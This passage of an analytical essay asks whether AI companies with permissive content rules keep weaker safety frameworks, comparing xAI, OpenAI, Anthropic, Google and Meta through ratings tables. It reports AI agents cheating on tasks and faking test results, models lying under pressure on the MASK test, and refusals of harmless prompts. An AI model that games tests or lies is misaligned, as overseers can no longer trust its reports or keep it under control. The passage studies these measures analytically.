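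Anthropic's change counts against the idea that loose content rules lead to loose safeguards. The company had not launched a "spicy" mode or planned erotica, and its models were among the most likely to refuse requests. It still weakened its most famous safety promise, while refusing to drop two limits for the Pentagon. OpenAI relaxed its content rules and parts of its safety framework within ten weeks in early 2025, which suggests a link, but competition could have pushed both companies to weaken their safeguards without looser content rules setting a precedent.

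### xAI's safety documents

xAI fits the idea of a link much better. In February 2025 it published a draft framework that covered only future models and promised a finished version within three months. It missed that deadline. In July it released Grok 4, then one of the most capable models in the world, without a system card, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized it publicly. The finished framework and a short card for Grok 4 appeared in late August.

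The finished document sets numerical limits, which many frameworks lack. xAI said it would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. To guard against loss of control, it required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI may have chosen that limit because models of the time did badly on the test, but it offers very little protection, since a model could lie almost half the time and still pass.

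xAI was late with these documents during the same months it trained Grok on sexual material and launched spicy mode, with two or three people on its AI safety team. It seems more likely that xAI neglected both content rules and catastrophic risk because it was hurried and had few safety staff than that neglecting one led it to neglect the other. xAI also did not reject every outside commitment on catastrophic risk. In July 2025 it signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while Meta refused to sign any of the code.

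Companies with stricter content rules have also released models without publishing a safety report first. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing its model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

### Do the most permissive companies score worst?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in its *AI Safety Index*. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only how companies manage risk. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whose measures include how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios.

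| Company | Content rules | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | Cheating rate, Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strict, with heavy filtering of biology and cyber | C+ | 35% | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | Relaxed in 2025, erotica still barred | C+ | 33% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Google | No explicit images | C | 20% | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
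| Meta | Very permissive internal guidelines until August 2025 | D range | 22% | |
| xAI | Most permissive on sexual images and politics | D range | 18% | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

The two companies with the most permissive records got the lowest grades in the institute's index. This is weak evidence because, with only five companies, a given pair would land in the bottom two places one time in ten even if permissiveness and safety were unrelated. Part of the pattern also comes from the scoring, since the index counts current harms, such as those a chatbot does to its users, and a company with loose content rules loses marks for them directly.

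SaferAI's narrower ratings don't follow the pattern. xAI still comes last, but Google scores slightly below Meta, even though Google never had Meta's loose rules on children or xAI's image editor.

Gray Swan's figures further complicate the link between permissive content rules and untrustworthy agents. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok 4.7, which comes from the more permissive company, while another Google model cheated in only 8.0% of runs. The gap between the two Google models is wider than the gap between Grok and the best model in the table. xAI ranks last if companies are compared by their best listed model, and Google ranks last if they are compared by their worst. Flash models are Google's cheaper and faster line, so the difference may depend more on how much training a company puts into a model than on its views about offensive content.

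Cheating is also a different danger from helping a terrorist. An agent that fakes its test results may one day be hard to control, but it might still refuse every question about anthrax. Grok 4.20 refused all 15 openly harmful biology prompts in RefusalBench, and it refused harmless ones less often than most of its rivals. A single "safety" score that averaged this result with Grok 4.7's cheating would not accurately describe either one.

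Comparing more companies would not help much, because there are too few large AI companies and they differ in too many ways. xAI is younger than Google, was trying to catch up, has an owner who enjoys provocation, and employed few safety staff. Any of these could explain both its content rules and its late safety documents. Companies are also hard to rank by permissiveness, because they can loosen some rules while tightening others. In the same year, OpenAI loosened its rules about public figures and tightened those about teenagers.

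A better test would compare models within one company. Engineers could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they may write erotica for adults, then measure how often each complies with requests for weapons help, with and without jailbreaks. If the permissive copy complied more often, that would show the defences overlap. Otherwise, that link could be set aside, leaving the questions about executives and precedent. OpenAI used this kind of paired experiment to study safe completions, and it probably had much of the necessary material while it was building adult mode.
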